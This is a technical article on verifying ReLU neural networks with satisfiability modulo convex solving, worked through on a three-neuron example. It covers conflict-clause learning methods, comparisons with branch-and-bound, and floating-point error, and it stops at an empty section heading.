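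The class contains every SAT problem, since a formula need not have any real variables. It also contains every feasibility problem for mixed-integer convex programs, which are like MILPs but allow curved convex constraints. The proof of this second result lists all the assignments of the 0/1 variables, up to 2ᵐ for m variables, so it shows that a translation exists but not that it is practical. A much shorter translation gives each 0/1 variable b a real-valued copy z, adds clauses that force z = 1 when b is true and z = 0 when b is false, and replaces b with z in the original constraints. Applied to a big-M program, this translation would keep every constant M, so removing them requires encoding the network directly.

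### The clauses for a ReLU

Sun and colleagues describe each neuron with two implications:

- if b, then h = t and t ≥ 0
- if not b, then h = 0 and t < 0

These are equivalent to four clauses: "not b, or h = t", "not b, or t ≥ 0", "b, or h = 0" and "b, or t < 0". A monotone formula can contain both b and "not b", because the argument about one-way implications switches only the aᵢ. Although t < 0 is the negation of t ≥ 0, both are linear and therefore convex, so each can appear in the formula as a separate constraint.

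The same pattern appears in one of the problems Shoukry and colleagues designed SMC to solve. A control system has to work out its state x from sensor readings, and an attacker may have falsified up to k of them. The variable bᵢ is true if sensor i is under attack. For each sensor, a clause requires that either bᵢ is true or the reading Yᵢ is within a bounded error of its predicted value Hᵢx. A pseudo-Boolean predicate limits the number of true bᵢ to k.

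Convex solvers work with constraints that include their boundary, so the strict inequality t < 0 must become t ≤ 0. This change is harmless because both phases give the same output at t = 0. At worst, a point with t = 0 appears under two patterns.

CalCS treats strict inequalities differently, by requiring a small margin ε. This worked well in one test, where a disk and a second disk without its boundary touched at a single point. CalCS correctly found that they have no point in common, while iSAT, an interval-based solver, returned a false solution. But a margin would be a mistake for a ReLU, because replacing t < 0 with t ≤ −ε would leave inputs with t between −ε and 0 in neither phase. If every counterexample were such an input, the solver would wrongly report the property as proved.

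### The example in full

For the three-neuron network and the query y ≥ 2.5, the complete formula consists of these clauses, with the strict inequalities closed:

- x1 ≥ −1
- x1 ≤ 1
- x2 ≥ −1
- x2 ≤ 1
- t1 = x1 + x2
- t2 = x1 − x2
- t3 = x1 − 1.5
- not b1, or h1 = t1
- not b1, or t1 ≥ 0
- b1, or h1 = 0
- b1, or t1 ≤ 0
- not b2, or h2 = t2
- not b2, or t2 ≥ 0
- b2, or h2 = 0
- b2, or t2 ≤ 0
- not b3, or h3 = t3
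- not b3, or t3 ≥ 0
- b3, or h3 = 0
- b3, or t3 ≤ 0
- y = h1 + h2 + h3
- y ≥ 2.5

The formula contains no M and no bounds on t1, t2 or t3. Its largest number is 2.5, which comes from the query. If the inputs ranged over a square a million units wide, only the first four clauses would change. Even if the inputs had no bounds, the formula would not exclude solutions like the one at (0, M + 3), which a big-M constraint excludes.

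Setting b1 and b2 to true and b3 to false satisfies six of the twelve neuron clauses and reduces the other six to linear constraints. The remaining constraints are equivalent to the infeasible LP given earlier for this pattern.

Without the constants, the four clauses for b1 put no upper limit on h1 while b1 is undecided. Indicator constraints leave the same gap in a MILP. Adding the sloping side of the triangle, h1 ≤ t1/2 + 1, as a separate clause supplies a limit. This constraint is convex, so the formula stays monotone, but it requires computing l and u, which the four exact clauses do not need. Loose bounds would make the extra clause less useful without affecting the exact ones.

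### Other input sets and properties

Any convex set of inputs can replace the square. If an image x may differ from a given image x′ by at most ε in Euclidean distance, the single clause ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε expresses this exactly. A purely linear encoding has to enclose this ball in a shape with flat faces. For an image of 784 pixels, the smallest box around the ball has corners at a distance of 28ε from x′, so a counterexample found in the box may be far outside the ball. Shoukry and colleagues use curved constraints to model a spacecraft docking with a space station. One limits the speed of approach, and another keeps the craft inside a cone visible to the station's docking sensors. Mixed-integer convex solvers also accept such constraints, so SMC has this advantage only over linear encodings. With curved constraints, the convex programs are no longer LPs.

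A property that can fail in several ways becomes a clause with several literals. To check that y always stays strictly between 0.5 and 2.5, the last clause of the example becomes "y ≥ 2.5, or y ≤ 0.5". This query is satisfiable, because the input (−1, 0.5) gives y = 0. For the digit classifier, one clause can list nine alternatives, one for each other digit scoring at least as high as the digit 7. A single formula then replaces nine separate queries.

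Replacing a strict inequality with a non-strict one can do more harm in the property than in the neurons. In the example, the property y ≤ 2 holds, and its negation is y > 2. Relaxing the negation to y ≥ 2 makes the query satisfiable, because the input (1, 0) gives exactly y = 2, so the solver reports a counterexample to a true property.

A property with a curved boundary fits a monotone SMC formula only if the forbidden region is a finite union of convex sets. "The robot never enters this disk" fits because the forbidden region is the disk itself, which is convex. "The robot never leaves this disk" does not fit, because the region outside a disk is not a finite union of convex sets.

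Both versions can be written as monotone SMC formulas when the region has flat sides. To keep two robots apart in three dimensions, Shoukry and colleagues give each pair six Boolean variables at every time step, one for each direction along each axis. Each variable, when true, enforces a minimum separation in its direction, and a pseudo-Boolean predicate requires at least one of the six to be true. A verifier can similarly replace the disk with a polygon drawn inside it and use one literal for each side. A robot that never leaves the polygon never leaves the disk, so a proof for the polygon also holds for the disk. A counterexample might lie outside the polygon but still inside the disk, which can be checked by measuring its distance from the disk's centre.

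## The solving loop: a SAT solver proposes, a convex program checks

The 21 clauses of the example mix true/false variables with equations and inequalities, and neither a SAT solver nor a convex solver can handle the whole list. The algorithm of Shoukry and colleagues gives each solver the part it can handle:

1. Replace each convex constraint with a Boolean variable aᵢ, and record which variable stands for which constraint.
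2. Ask the SAT solver for values of all the Boolean variables that satisfy the resulting formula. If there are none, stop: the query is unsatisfiable.
3. Collect the constraints whose aᵢ is true, and ask the convex solver whether some point satisfies them all. If so, stop: the query is satisfiable, and the point includes a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, add a clause that forbids this combination of aᵢ, and go back to step 2.

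Their prototype, SatEX, uses the solver Z3 for step 2 and CPLEX for step 3.

The loop follows a standard scheme from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the field that extends SAT solving to statements about numbers and other objects. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016) illustrates the scheme with the formula "(x ≥ 0 or 2x + y ≥ 1) and y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1". The SAT solver first picks x ≥ 0, which contradicts the last two constraints, so the solver adds a clause forbidding those three together. It then picks 2x + y ≥ 1, which contradicts the same two constraints, and adds a second clause to forbid that combination. No assignment remains, so the formula has no solution.

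SMC differs from this scheme in how it handles false constraints. When the SAT solver makes 2x + y ≥ 1 false, a general SMT solver must enforce the negation, 2x + y < 1, but SMC can leave the constraint out because its implications are one-way.

### The sum of slacks

For step 3, Shoukry and colleagues turn the yes/no question into an optimization problem. Each constraint gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 gets a slack sᵢ, the amount by which x may violate it, and the solver chooses x and the slacks to

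minimize |s1| + … + |sL| subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ sᵢ for i = 1, …, L,

where L is the number of constraints switched on. An equation h(x) = 0 becomes h(x) = sᵢ. This problem always has feasible points, because large enough slacks make any x acceptable. The minimum is the smallest total violation that any x can achieve.

The minimum sum of absolute slacks is 0 exactly when the original constraints are consistent. If some x satisfies all of them, every slack can be 0, and a sum of absolute values cannot be negative. Conversely, if the minimum is 0, every slack must be 0 there, so the corresponding x satisfies every original constraint.

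The second half of this argument assumes that some x reaches the minimum. The constraint eˣ ≤ 0 has no solution, but the slack needed to satisfy it approaches 0 as x goes to −∞. In the 2017 version of the paper, Shoukry and colleagues require that the optimum be zero and achieved. In the 2018 version, they write that it is always achieved, which is false for eˣ ≤ 0 when x is unbounded. Linear programs don't have this problem because a feasible LP whose objective is bounded below always attains its minimum. The gap therefore does not affect ReLU queries with linear constraints.

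A floating-point solver rarely returns a sum of exactly 0, so the algorithm accepts any sum up to δ, a small positive tolerance that the user chooses. If the solver gets within δ of the true minimum, a consistent set of constraints always passes, and a set whose minimum exceeds δ always fails. A contradictory set with a minimum between 0 and δ may pass or fail. For instance, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and the query y ≥ 2.000001, the input (1, 0) misses the target by only 10⁻⁶, so the solver could report a counterexample even though y never exceeds 2. Shoukry and colleagues call an algorithm with this guarantee δ-complete.

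### One pass through the example

In the three-neuron example with the query y ≥ 2.5, step 1 creates 21 variables aᵢ. Nine of them are alone in their clauses, so they must be true. They stand for the four input bounds, the equations for t1, t2, t3 and y, and the negated property. The other twelve depend on the indicator variables.

Suppose the SAT solver begins by making b1, b2 and b3 true, so that all three neurons are active. This forces six more of the aᵢ to be true, and the convex solver receives 15 constraints:

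- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- t1 = x1 + x2, t2 = x1 − x2 and t3 = x1 − 1.5
- h1 = t1, h2 = t2 and h3 = t3
- t1 ≥ 0, t2 ≥ 0 and t3 ≥ 0
- y = h1 + h2 + h3 and y ≥ 2.5

The constraint t3 ≥ 0 requires x1 ≥ 1.5, but x1 can be at most 1. The slacks have to close this gap, so their sum is at least 0.5. The point x1 = 1.5, x2 = 0, with y = 3, achieves this minimum because it violates x1 ≤ 1 by 0.5 and satisfies the other 14 constraints. Since 0.5 is far above any sensible δ, the check fails.

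The simplest clause to add, which Shoukry and colleagues call the trivial certificate, requires at least one of the 15 variables to be false. Nine of them are always true, so at least one of the six that belong to the neurons must be false. Those six are true whenever their neurons are active, so the clause amounts to "not b1, or not b2, or not b3", which rules out only the pattern just tested.

The query is unsatisfiable, so the remaining seven patterns fail too. Refuting it this way takes eight checks, after which the SAT solver has no assignments left. The loop can end sooner if the query is satisfiable. If the query were y ≥ 1.5, three of the eight patterns would contain a counterexample, so the loop would need between one and six checks, depending on which patterns the SAT solver proposed first.

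The count of eight assumes that the SAT solver switches on only the constraints it has to. When b1 is true, no clause prevents the solver from also making the variable for h1 = 0 true, and the convex program then contains both h1 = t1 and h1 = 0. The trivial clause also includes the unnecessary constraint, so the solver can propose the same pattern again without it. Each neuron has seven permitted combinations of its four variables aᵢ, so the worst order would take 7³ = 343 checks. To avoid this, before each check a solver can set to false every aᵢ that no clause requires to be true. This is safe because the original clauses never negate an aᵢ and the learned clauses contain only negated ones.

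### Why the loop ends, and how long it can take

Every pass through the loop either gives an answer or adds a clause that the current assignment violates, so the SAT solver can't propose that assignment again. The loop must stop because the formula has finitely many Boolean variables and therefore finitely many assignments. Each check also finishes, because the convex solver only has to come within a fixed distance of the minimum, which standard methods do in finitely many steps.

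The loop never discards a solution, apart from the leeway that δ allows. A learned clause removes only assignments that activate a contradictory set of constraints, and adding constraints to such a set cannot make it consistent. If the SAT solver runs out of assignments, the query is therefore unsatisfiable.

Shoukry and colleagues note that the number of passes can be exponential in the number of convex constraints. For a network with M ReLUs, the loop makes at most 2ᴹ checks with the trivial clause if the solver clears unnecessary constraints. It makes exactly 2ᴹ when the property holds, because every pattern satisfies the Boolean part at the start and each check removes only one. Proving a property of a network with 30 ReLUs this way would take about a billion LPs, or 12 days at a thousandth of a second each. The trivial clause is enough to prove that the loop terminates, but a practical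 solver needs shorter clauses that involve only the constraints in conflict.

The SAT solver also starts with little to guide its guesses. In the verifier that Sun and colleagues built for a robot, the solver proposes phases without using the network's weights, the robot's motion or what the robot's sensors can detect. It gets this information only through the clauses it learns from failed checks.

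### The contrast with branch-and-bound

A mixed-integer solver first lets the Boolean variables take any real value between 0 and 1 and solves a relaxation that contains all the variables. SMC instead first replaces the convex constraints with Boolean variables and solves a purely logical problem. Shoukry and colleagues also compare cutting planes with SMC's learned clauses. Cutting planes, which are extra inequalities like those of Anderson and colleagues, remove part of the continuous search space, while learned clauses remove part of the discrete one.

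A branch-and-bound solver searches a tree. No phase is fixed at the root, each level fixes one more, and each of the 2ᴹ leaves is a complete pattern. At a leaf, every binary variable is fixed, so the relaxation is equivalent to the convex program that SMC checks. Basic SMC solves programs only at the leaves. A branch-and-bound solver that could never discard a branch early would solve 2ᴹ⁺¹ − 1 programs, or 15 in the example where SMC solves 8. Skipping the inner nodes therefore saves at most about half the programs.

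Inner nodes can save far more than that. Once interval arithmetic had shown that neuron 3 is never active, branch-and-bound refuted the example's query with five LPs. Given the same fact as the clause "not b3", SMC needs four checks, one for each remaining pattern. But if the network had ten more neurons whose outputs all had weight 0 in y, SMC with trivial clauses would need 4,096 checks, because every combination of the irrelevant phases counts as a new pattern. Branch-and-bound could still finish with five LPs, since it never needs to branch on the new neurons.

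In return, SMC's convex programs usually have far fewer variables and constraints than a mixed-integer relaxation, according to Shoukry and colleagues. One of their applications is planning a robot's route through a space divided into regions. A proposed route puts the robot in one region at each time step, so the convex program includes only that region's boundaries for that step, whereas a mixed-integer relaxation has to include the boundaries of every region at every step.

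Fewer constraints drop out for a ReLU network, since each neuron contributes one equation and one inequality in either phase. The larger saving is in variables, because once every phase is fixed, each t and h is an affine function of the input and a solver can eliminate them all. The LP for an ACAS Xu network then has 5 variables, one inequality for each of the 300 ReLUs, and the constraints for the inputs and the property. A relaxation can't be reduced this far, because the output of an undecided neuron is not yet a function of the input and needs its own variable.

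SMC also gains when the Boolean part is hard to satisfy. For example, a SAT solver can refute the four clauses "b1 or b2", "b1 or not b2", "not b1 or b2" and "not b1 or not b2" without solving any convex programs. Written as linear inequalities, the clauses all hold at b1 = b2 = 0.5, so a mixed-integer solver that relied on the relaxation alone would have to branch. According to Shoukry and colleagues, SMC is faster on problems with many Boolean variables and constraints, while mixed-integer solvers can be faster when the Boolean structure is simple. A ReLU network can have thousands of indicator variables, but its Boolean structure is simple because no clause in its encoding connects one neuron to another. A SAT solver therefore has nothing to deduce until the loop has learned some clauses.

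The main weakness of basic SMC is that it doesn't check the convex constraints until a pattern is complete. In the example, b3 cannot be true whatever the other neurons do, but the SAT solver still chooses phases for neurons 1 and 2 before the convex solver runs. Monniaux explains that current SMT solvers commonly test the partial assignment each time the SAT solver makes a choice, and may also report when the constraints chosen so far imply that another one holds or fails. In the example, one LP with the nine permanent constraints, h3 = t3 and t3 ≥ 0 would rule out all four patterns in which b3 is true.

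Such tests require solving more convex programs, so the convex solver should add and remove constraints without restarting. They also find only contradictions among the phases already fixed. The exact clauses do not limit the output of an undecided neuron, so detecting other contradictions requires a relaxation such as the triangle.

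## Learning short conflict clauses from infeasible patterns

A clause that involves fewer neurons than the trivial clause rules out more patterns. A clause with k literals is false only when all k literals are false, which fixes k of the network's M indicators and leaves the other M − k free. The clause therefore removes 2ᴹ⁻ᵏ patterns. In the three-neuron example, "not b1, or not b2, or not b3" removes one pattern, and "not b3" removes four. In an ACAS Xu network, a two-literal clause removes a quarter of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

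The length of the conflict clauses limits how short a proof can be. A clause with k literals rules out a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the activation patterns, and these fractions must add up to at least 1 before the SAT solver runs out of assignments. If every conflict in a query involves at least 20 neurons, refuting the query takes at least 2²⁰ clauses, about a million.

To learn a short clause, the solver must find a small set of contradictory constraints in the infeasible program. Shoukry and colleagues describe three ways to look for such a set.

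### Irreducible infeasible sets

An irreducible infeasible set (IIS) is a contradictory set of constraints that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The 15-constraint program for the all-active pattern contains two:

- x1 ≤ 1, t3 = x1 − 1.5 and t3 ≥ 0, which require x1 to be at most 1 and at least 1.5
- x1 ≤ 1, the equations for t1, t2, t3 and y, the equations h1 = t1, h2 = t2 and h3 = t3, and y ≥ 2.5, which require 3x1 − 1.5 to be at least 2.5 although it cannot exceed 1.5

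The clause learned from an IIS requires at least one of the set's constraints to be switched off. Like the trivial clause, it omits the permanent constraints. In the three-constraint set, the only other constraint is t3 ≥ 0, which is always switched on when neuron 3 is active, so the clause amounts to "not b3". In the nine-constraint set, the other constraints are the three equations hᵢ = tᵢ, so the clause is "not b1, or not b2, or not b3". This is no better than the trivial clause, even though the set is irreducible.

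Deletion filtering finds an IIS by removing one constraint at a time and solving the remaining program. If that program is still infeasible, the filter discards the constraint; otherwise it puts the constraint back. The filter solves one convex program per constraint, or 15 here, and the IIS it finds depends on the order in which it tests the constraints. If it starts with t3 ≥ 0, the other constraints still contradict y ≥ 2.5, so it discards t3 ≥ 0 and ends with the nine-constraint set. If it starts with y ≥ 2.5, it ends with the three-constraint set.

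In this example, the filter can avoid the problem by keeping the permanent constraints and removing both constraints of a neuron together. Whatever the order, it finds that neurons 1 and 2 are unnecessary and neuron 3 is essential, so solving three programs is enough to find "not b3". Order can still matter in other networks. If neuron 1 alone causes one conflict and neurons 2 and 3 together cause another, a filter that removes neuron 1 first ends with the longer clause. Finding the smallest IIS can require solving a program for every subset of the constraints.

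QuickXplain, a faster method from constraint programming, tests constraints in groups. If half of them contradict each other, solving a single program is enough to discard the other half. The number of programs grows in proportion to the size of the IIS and only logarithmically with the number of constraints. For an ACAS Xu network, whose phases contribute 600 constraints, finding a conflict of five would take within a small factor of 50 programs, whereas deletion filtering takes 600. QuickXplain also lets the user choose which constraints to prefer in the explanation.

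### Slack-based clauses

Shoukry and colleagues' second method saves time by reusing the slacks from the failed check, but it does not guarantee an irreducible result. A constraint with a nonzero slack at the optimum belongs to some IIS, but the constraints with nonzero slacks may not include a whole IIS. In the example, the solution x1 = 1.5, x2 = 0 violates only x1 ≤ 1, which is satisfiable on its own.

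The method therefore builds up a set of constraints, starting with the one that has the smallest slack. It then adds the constraint with the largest slack, then the second largest, and so on, solving a program after each addition. When the set becomes infeasible, its constraints form the clause. This order is based on Shoukry and colleagues' conjecture that the constraints with the largest slacks are the most likely to conflict with the one that has the smallest.

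In the example, the slacks give this method little guidance, because 14 of the 15 are zero and the order among those 14 is arbitrary. If the search starts with t3 ≥ 0 and adds x1 ≤ 1 and then t3 = x1 − 1.5, it finds "not b3" after solving two programs. If it starts with t1 ≥ 0, that constraint stays in the set even though the conflict doesn't depend on it, and the best possible clause is "not b1, or not b3".

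*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method, elastic filtering, to ReLU networks. It adds slacks only to the constraints that come from phase choices. It then repeatedly solves the problem and forces the largest slack to zero, until no solution remains. The constraints whose slacks it forced to zero form the conflict.

With a separate slack for each constraint, the filter can produce a longer clause than necessary on the example. The input bounds and y ≥ 2.5 must now hold exactly, so t3 ≥ 0 needs a slack of 0.5 and the three equations hᵢ = tᵢ need a total slack of 1. A simplex solver returns a corner of the feasible region, where all of that total is on a single equation. The filter enforces that equation because its slack is the largest, and the slack of 1 moves to another equation. After three rounds, the filter produces the three-literal clause, although enforcing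 t3 ≥ 0 in the first round would have given "not b3".

### Prefix-based clauses

The third method suits problems whose choices come in a natural order, such as a robot's route. If the regions chosen for the first four time steps are too far apart for the robot to reach in time, every route that begins with them fails, and one clause about those four steps rules them all out. The method arranges the constraints in order and finds the longest consistent prefix. The clause rules out that prefix combined with the next constraint, which contradicts it.

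Shoukry and colleagues find the prefix with a single convex program. They minimize the sum of slacks as before, but add the requirement

(s̄/δ)·(|s1| + … + |sᵢ₋₁|) ≤ |sᵢ| for i = 2, …, L,

where δ is the solver's tolerance and s̄ is an upper bound on the total slack that any point in the bounded domain could need. A violation early in the order then forces much larger slacks later, so the solver postpones the first violation for as long as it can.

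The ratio s̄/δ is the kind of large constant that SMC was meant to avoid. With s̄ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it is a million. Once one slack exceeds 10⁻⁵, the next three must be at least 10, 10⁷ and 10¹³, and floating-point arithmetic cannot handle a long sequence that grows this way. A binary search on the length of the prefix would find the same clause without the constant, by solving about log₂ L ordinary programs.

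To qualify for this method, a formula must contain a chain of forced choices. Once the solver fixes every indicator that is false in the current assignment, the formula must imply b1, and also that b1 implies b2, b2 implies b3, and so on. Route planning qualifies because the robot starts in a known region and must always move to a neighbouring one, so excluding all but one neighbour forces the next step. Shoukry and colleagues also give a formula that does not qualify, "b0 or b1 or b2", in which each variable switches on its own constraint. If b0 is false, the formula reduces to "b1 or b2", which implies neither b1 nor b2.

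ReLU indicators fail in the same way, because no clause links one neuron's indicator to another's. Giving each phase its own variable, with exactly one of the two true, would formally meet the definition but would not shorten the clauses.

A prefix clause for a ReLU network would still be valid, but its length would depend on the order of the neurons, which the network only partly determines. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the full three-literal clause, while an order that begins with neuron 3 gives "not b3". In a network of 300 neurons ordered by number, a conflict between neurons 1 and 200 would produce a 200-literal clause.

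For a program with n constraints, the costs given by Shoukry and colleagues are:

| Certificate | Convex programs needed | Constraints in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | all n |
| Smallest IIS | exponential in n | the fewest possible |
| Any IIS | logarithmic in n, linear in the size of the IIS | none unnecessary, but perhaps not the fewest |
| Slack-based | logarithmic in n, linear in the length of the clause | possibly some unnecessary |
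| Prefix-based | 1 | everything up to the first contradiction |

The slack-based method keeps the number of convex programs logarithmic only if it adds constraints in groups, as QuickXplain does. The basic version adds them one at a time and may need to solve about n programs.

### Farkas multipliers

For linear constraints, a solver can often get a short clause without solving any more programs. Farkas' lemma states that a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is plainly false, such as −0.5 ≥ 0. The weights are called Farkas multipliers. When the inequalities are written in the form "… ≥ 0", their multipliers cannot be negative, but an equation's multiplier can have either sign. The constraints with nonzero multipliers contradict each other on their own, so the clause can leave out the rest.

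The three-constraint IIS of the example has multipliers of 1:

(1 − x1) + (x1 − 1.5 − t3) + t3 = −0.5.

The first and last terms must be at least 0 and the middle one must equal 0, so their sum cannot be negative. For the nine-constraint IIS, the multiplier is 3 for x1 ≤ 1 and either 1 or −1 for the other constraints, and the sum is −1.

An LP solver can produce multipliers as a by-product of proving infeasibility. In the sum-of-slacks problem, they are the solution of the dual, which maximizes the size of the contradiction over multipliers between −1 and 1. The three-constraint IIS gives a contradiction of 0.5, while the nine-constraint IIS must be scaled down by a factor of 3 to meet these bounds and gives only 1/3. The optimal multipliers therefore correspond to the three-constraint set, and the check that SMC has already made yields "not b3" without extra computation. The slacks from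 the same check pointed only to x1 ≤ 1. In other problems, the optimal multipliers may combine several separate conflicts, and the solver then has to trim the clause.

According to Shoukry and colleagues, CalCS already used dual information to explain conflicts. For neural networks, *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) suggested deriving clauses from Farkas multipliers, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) still listed this as future work. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that derives clauses this way. They contrast it with earlier approaches that called an LP solver repeatedly to find each clause.

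They illustrate the method on a network with inputs i1, i2 and i3 between 0 and 1 and the output

o = max(0, 2i2 + i3) − max(0, i1 − i2).

The query is whether o can be −2 or less. Call the neuron that computes max(0, i1 − i2) neuron 1 and the other neuron 2. For each neuron, a variable aⱼ stands for its output minus its weighted sum. This is never negative, and it is 0 when the neuron is active. Combining the network's equations gives

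i1 − 3i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0.

If neuron 1 is active, a1 = 0. The left side is then at most −1, reached when i1 = 1, i2 = i3 = a2 = 0 and o = −2, so it cannot equal 0. The contradiction uses six bounds, but only a1 ≤ 0 comes from a choice of phase. PICID therefore learns that neuron 1 cannot be active, whatever the phase of neuron 2. If one of the bounds had been derived from others, PICID would have traced it back until only the query's own bounds and the chosen phases remained.

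The clause omits neuron 2 because PICID always enforces a2 ≥ 0, which means a neuron's output is at least its weighted sum. SMC's four exact clauses do not provide this bound while a neuron is undecided.

### The complete run

With "not b3" as the first learned clause, SMC refutes the example's query in five checks instead of eight:

| Check | Active neurons | Contradiction | Learned clause | Patterns newly removed |
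|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | t3 ≥ 0 requires x1 ≥ 1.5 | not b3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | y = 2x1 is at most 2 | not b1, or not b2, or b3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | y = x1 + x2 is at most 2 | not b1, or b2, or b3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | y = x1 − x2 is at most 2 | b1, or not b2, or b3 | 1 |
| 5 | none | y = 0 | b1, or b2, or b3 | 1 |

The SAT solver finishes the proof by itself. The first clause makes b3 false. The clauses from checks 2 and 3 then force b1 to be false, while those from checks 4 and 5 force it to be true. Proposing the patterns in any other order would also have taken five checks, provided that the first pattern with neuron 3 active gave the clause "not b3".

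Choosing a different IIS would not shorten the last four clauses. For example, if the clause from check 2 left out neuron 2, nothing would limit h2, and y could reach 2.5. The same holds for any network with one hidden layer, one output and nonzero output weights. In such networks, every pattern that some allowed input produces needs its own check, so short clauses can save checks only on patterns that no allowed input produces.

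If the example instead gains ten neurons with output weight 0, they do not affect the output, and the conflicts in checks 2 to 5 do not involve them. Each three-literal clause therefore removes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Once the solver has the clause "not b3", four more checks can be enough.

### Why early layers give shorter clauses

Sun and colleagues observed that conflicts among neurons in early layers are more powerful than conflicts in later layers. They used this to explain why a network with two hidden layers produced about ten times as many conflict clauses as a network with the same number of neurons in one hidden layer.

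The geometry of the first layer supports this explanation. The weighted sum of a first-layer neuron is an affine function of the input, so each phase restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane. By Helly's theorem, if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have no common point. An IIS of first-layer phases and input bounds therefore contains at most d + 1 inequalities. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a clause learned from such an IIS has at most six literals and rules out at least 1/64 of all patterns.

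The weighted sum of a second-layer neuron depends on the outputs of the first layer. If a conflict leaves out the phase of a first-layer neuron, that neuron's output is unrestricted and can usually be adjusted to remove the contradiction, so a conflict involving a second-layer neuron tends to include the phase of every first-layer neuron connected to it. In an ACAS Xu network this adds as many as 50 literals, and a clause with 51 literals removes only one pattern in 2⁵¹. Conflicts in the third layer can involve 100 earlier neurons. For a network whose input is a 784-pixel image, Helly's theorem gives a much weaker limit of 785, but the dependence on earlier layers is the same.

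### When a short clause is worth its cost

In their tests on sensors under attack, Shoukry and colleagues found that IIS-based clauses were often no better than slack-based ones in total running time because, although irreducible, they took too long to find. In the robot problems, which have the required chain of choices, prefix-based clauses performed better than IIS-based ones.

The three-neuron example shows the same trade-off. Deletion filtering on the six phase constraints after each of the five failed checks would add 30 programs, for a total of 35, compared with only eight with the trivial clause. With the ten extra neurons, which bring the number of phase constraints to 26, four checks with filtering would take 4 + 4 × 26 = 108 programs if each filter ends at the conflict over y, compared with 4,096 with the trivial clause.

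Liu and colleagues also found elastic filtering slow, so they ran it in parallel with the search. In their experiments, ten threads searched for a solution while ten others analysed infeasible patterns and put the resulting clauses in a shared pool. The analysing threads worked only on the latest patterns. They first tested all the constraints together, because the LP sometimes could not reproduce a contradiction that the underlying verifier, Marabou, had found, and adding constraints one by one would then have been wasted effort.

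In one query about a digit classifier, a few learned clauses helped DeepCDCL finish after exploring 17 states, compared with 179 for Marabou alone. An early conflict showed that a neuron a could not be active, and another showed that a neuron b could not be active while a was inactive, so b had to be inactive throughout. Adding this fact near the top of the search ruled out the active phase of a third neuron, c. A final conflict showed that a and c could not both be inactive, which completed the proof.

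The benefit was mostly limited to unsatisfiable queries. On the digit classifiers, DeepCDCL solved four more of these than Marabou but six fewer satisfiable ones. Liu and colleagues explain that once their solver enters a part of the search space with no counterexample, it stays there until it has proved that none exists, while Marabou's threads can search a larger area.

### Reusing clauses for later queries

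A conflict clause is more useful if it can be reused in later queries. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call one query a refinement of another if both concern the same network and the new query allows no additional inputs or violating outputs. Every conflict clause for the old query remains valid for the new one, because tightening the constraints cannot make an infeasible pattern feasible. For example, when a verifier searches for the largest safe change to an image, the clauses it learns for one limit ε on the change remain valid for every smaller ε.

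Their program stores the clauses and uses a SAT solver to apply them during a branch-and-bound search. It doesn't store a new clause that contains every literal of an existing one, since the existing clause already rules out everything the new one would. The method made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on three kinds of task.

A solver that records the full IIS behind each clause can reuse some clauses even when the new query is not a refinement. In the example, "not b3" depends only on x1 ≤ 1 and the equation for t3, so it remains valid for any property of y. The other four clauses depend on y ≥ 2.5. If the query changes to y ≥ 1.5, the clause from check 2 would exclude counterexamples such as (1, 0), so the solver must discard it.

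## Which numerical errors remain without big-M

Every clause that SMC learns depends on a convex solver correctly finding a contradiction, and convex solvers use floating-point arithmetic. Sun and colleagues prefer SMC to mixed-integer encodings partly because big-M constants cause numerical instability. SMC does remove the errors that come from M itself, such as a neuron that outputs 2.5 while its 0/1 variable is treated as zero, because a SAT solver sets that variable to exactly true or false.

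Two sources of error remain without big-M. The convex solver rounds its results and accepts constraints that hold only within a tolerance, so it can wrongly classify an activation pattern as feasible or infeasible. Also, both SMC and mixed-integer encodings model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after nearly every operation, so a proof about the model may not hold for the deployed network.

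### What δ-completeness guarantees

Shoukry and colleagues build the convex solver's tolerance into the guarantee for SMC. A δ-relaxation of a formula replaces each constraint f(x) ≤ 0 with f(x) ≤ δₖ and each equation h(x) = 0 with |h(x)| ≤ δₖ, where the δₖ are nonnegative and sum to at most δ. A δ-complete solver may return "satisfiable" if some δ-relaxation has a solution, but "unsatisfiable" only if the original formula has none.

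The permitted error can therefore only cause false alarms, as in the earlier query y ≥ 2.000001. Running the network on the returned x1 and x2 exposes the error, as it does for a false counterexample from a mixed-integer solver.

Shoukry and colleagues consider this leeway acceptable in practice. They argue that if a tiny perturbation changes the answer, the system or the model usually lacks robustness. But in a deep network, a tiny allowance in one constraint can have a large effect on the output. In the earlier example of six layers of 50 neurons with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, an error of 10⁻⁵ in one first-layer output changes each second-layer sum by 5·10⁻⁶. Each further layer can multiply the change by up to 25, so in the worst case it is nearly 2 by the sixth layer.

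The answer "unsatisfiable" is the safety proof, and it comes with no input to test. It is correct as long as the convex solver always gets within δ of the minimum total slack. For a consistent pattern that minimum is 0, so the solver returns at most δ and accepts the pattern. Shoukry and colleagues base this on convergence theorems that assume exact arithmetic. For floating-point solvers, they say δ must stay above a lower bound that grows in proportion to the machine precision (about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision) and depends weakly on the problem. But the user chooses δ, and the algorithm doesn't check that it exceeds this bound for a particular network. The badly scaled LP in Gurobi's manual shows that a solver can also be wrong by far more than its tolerance.

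### How one wrong verdict spreads

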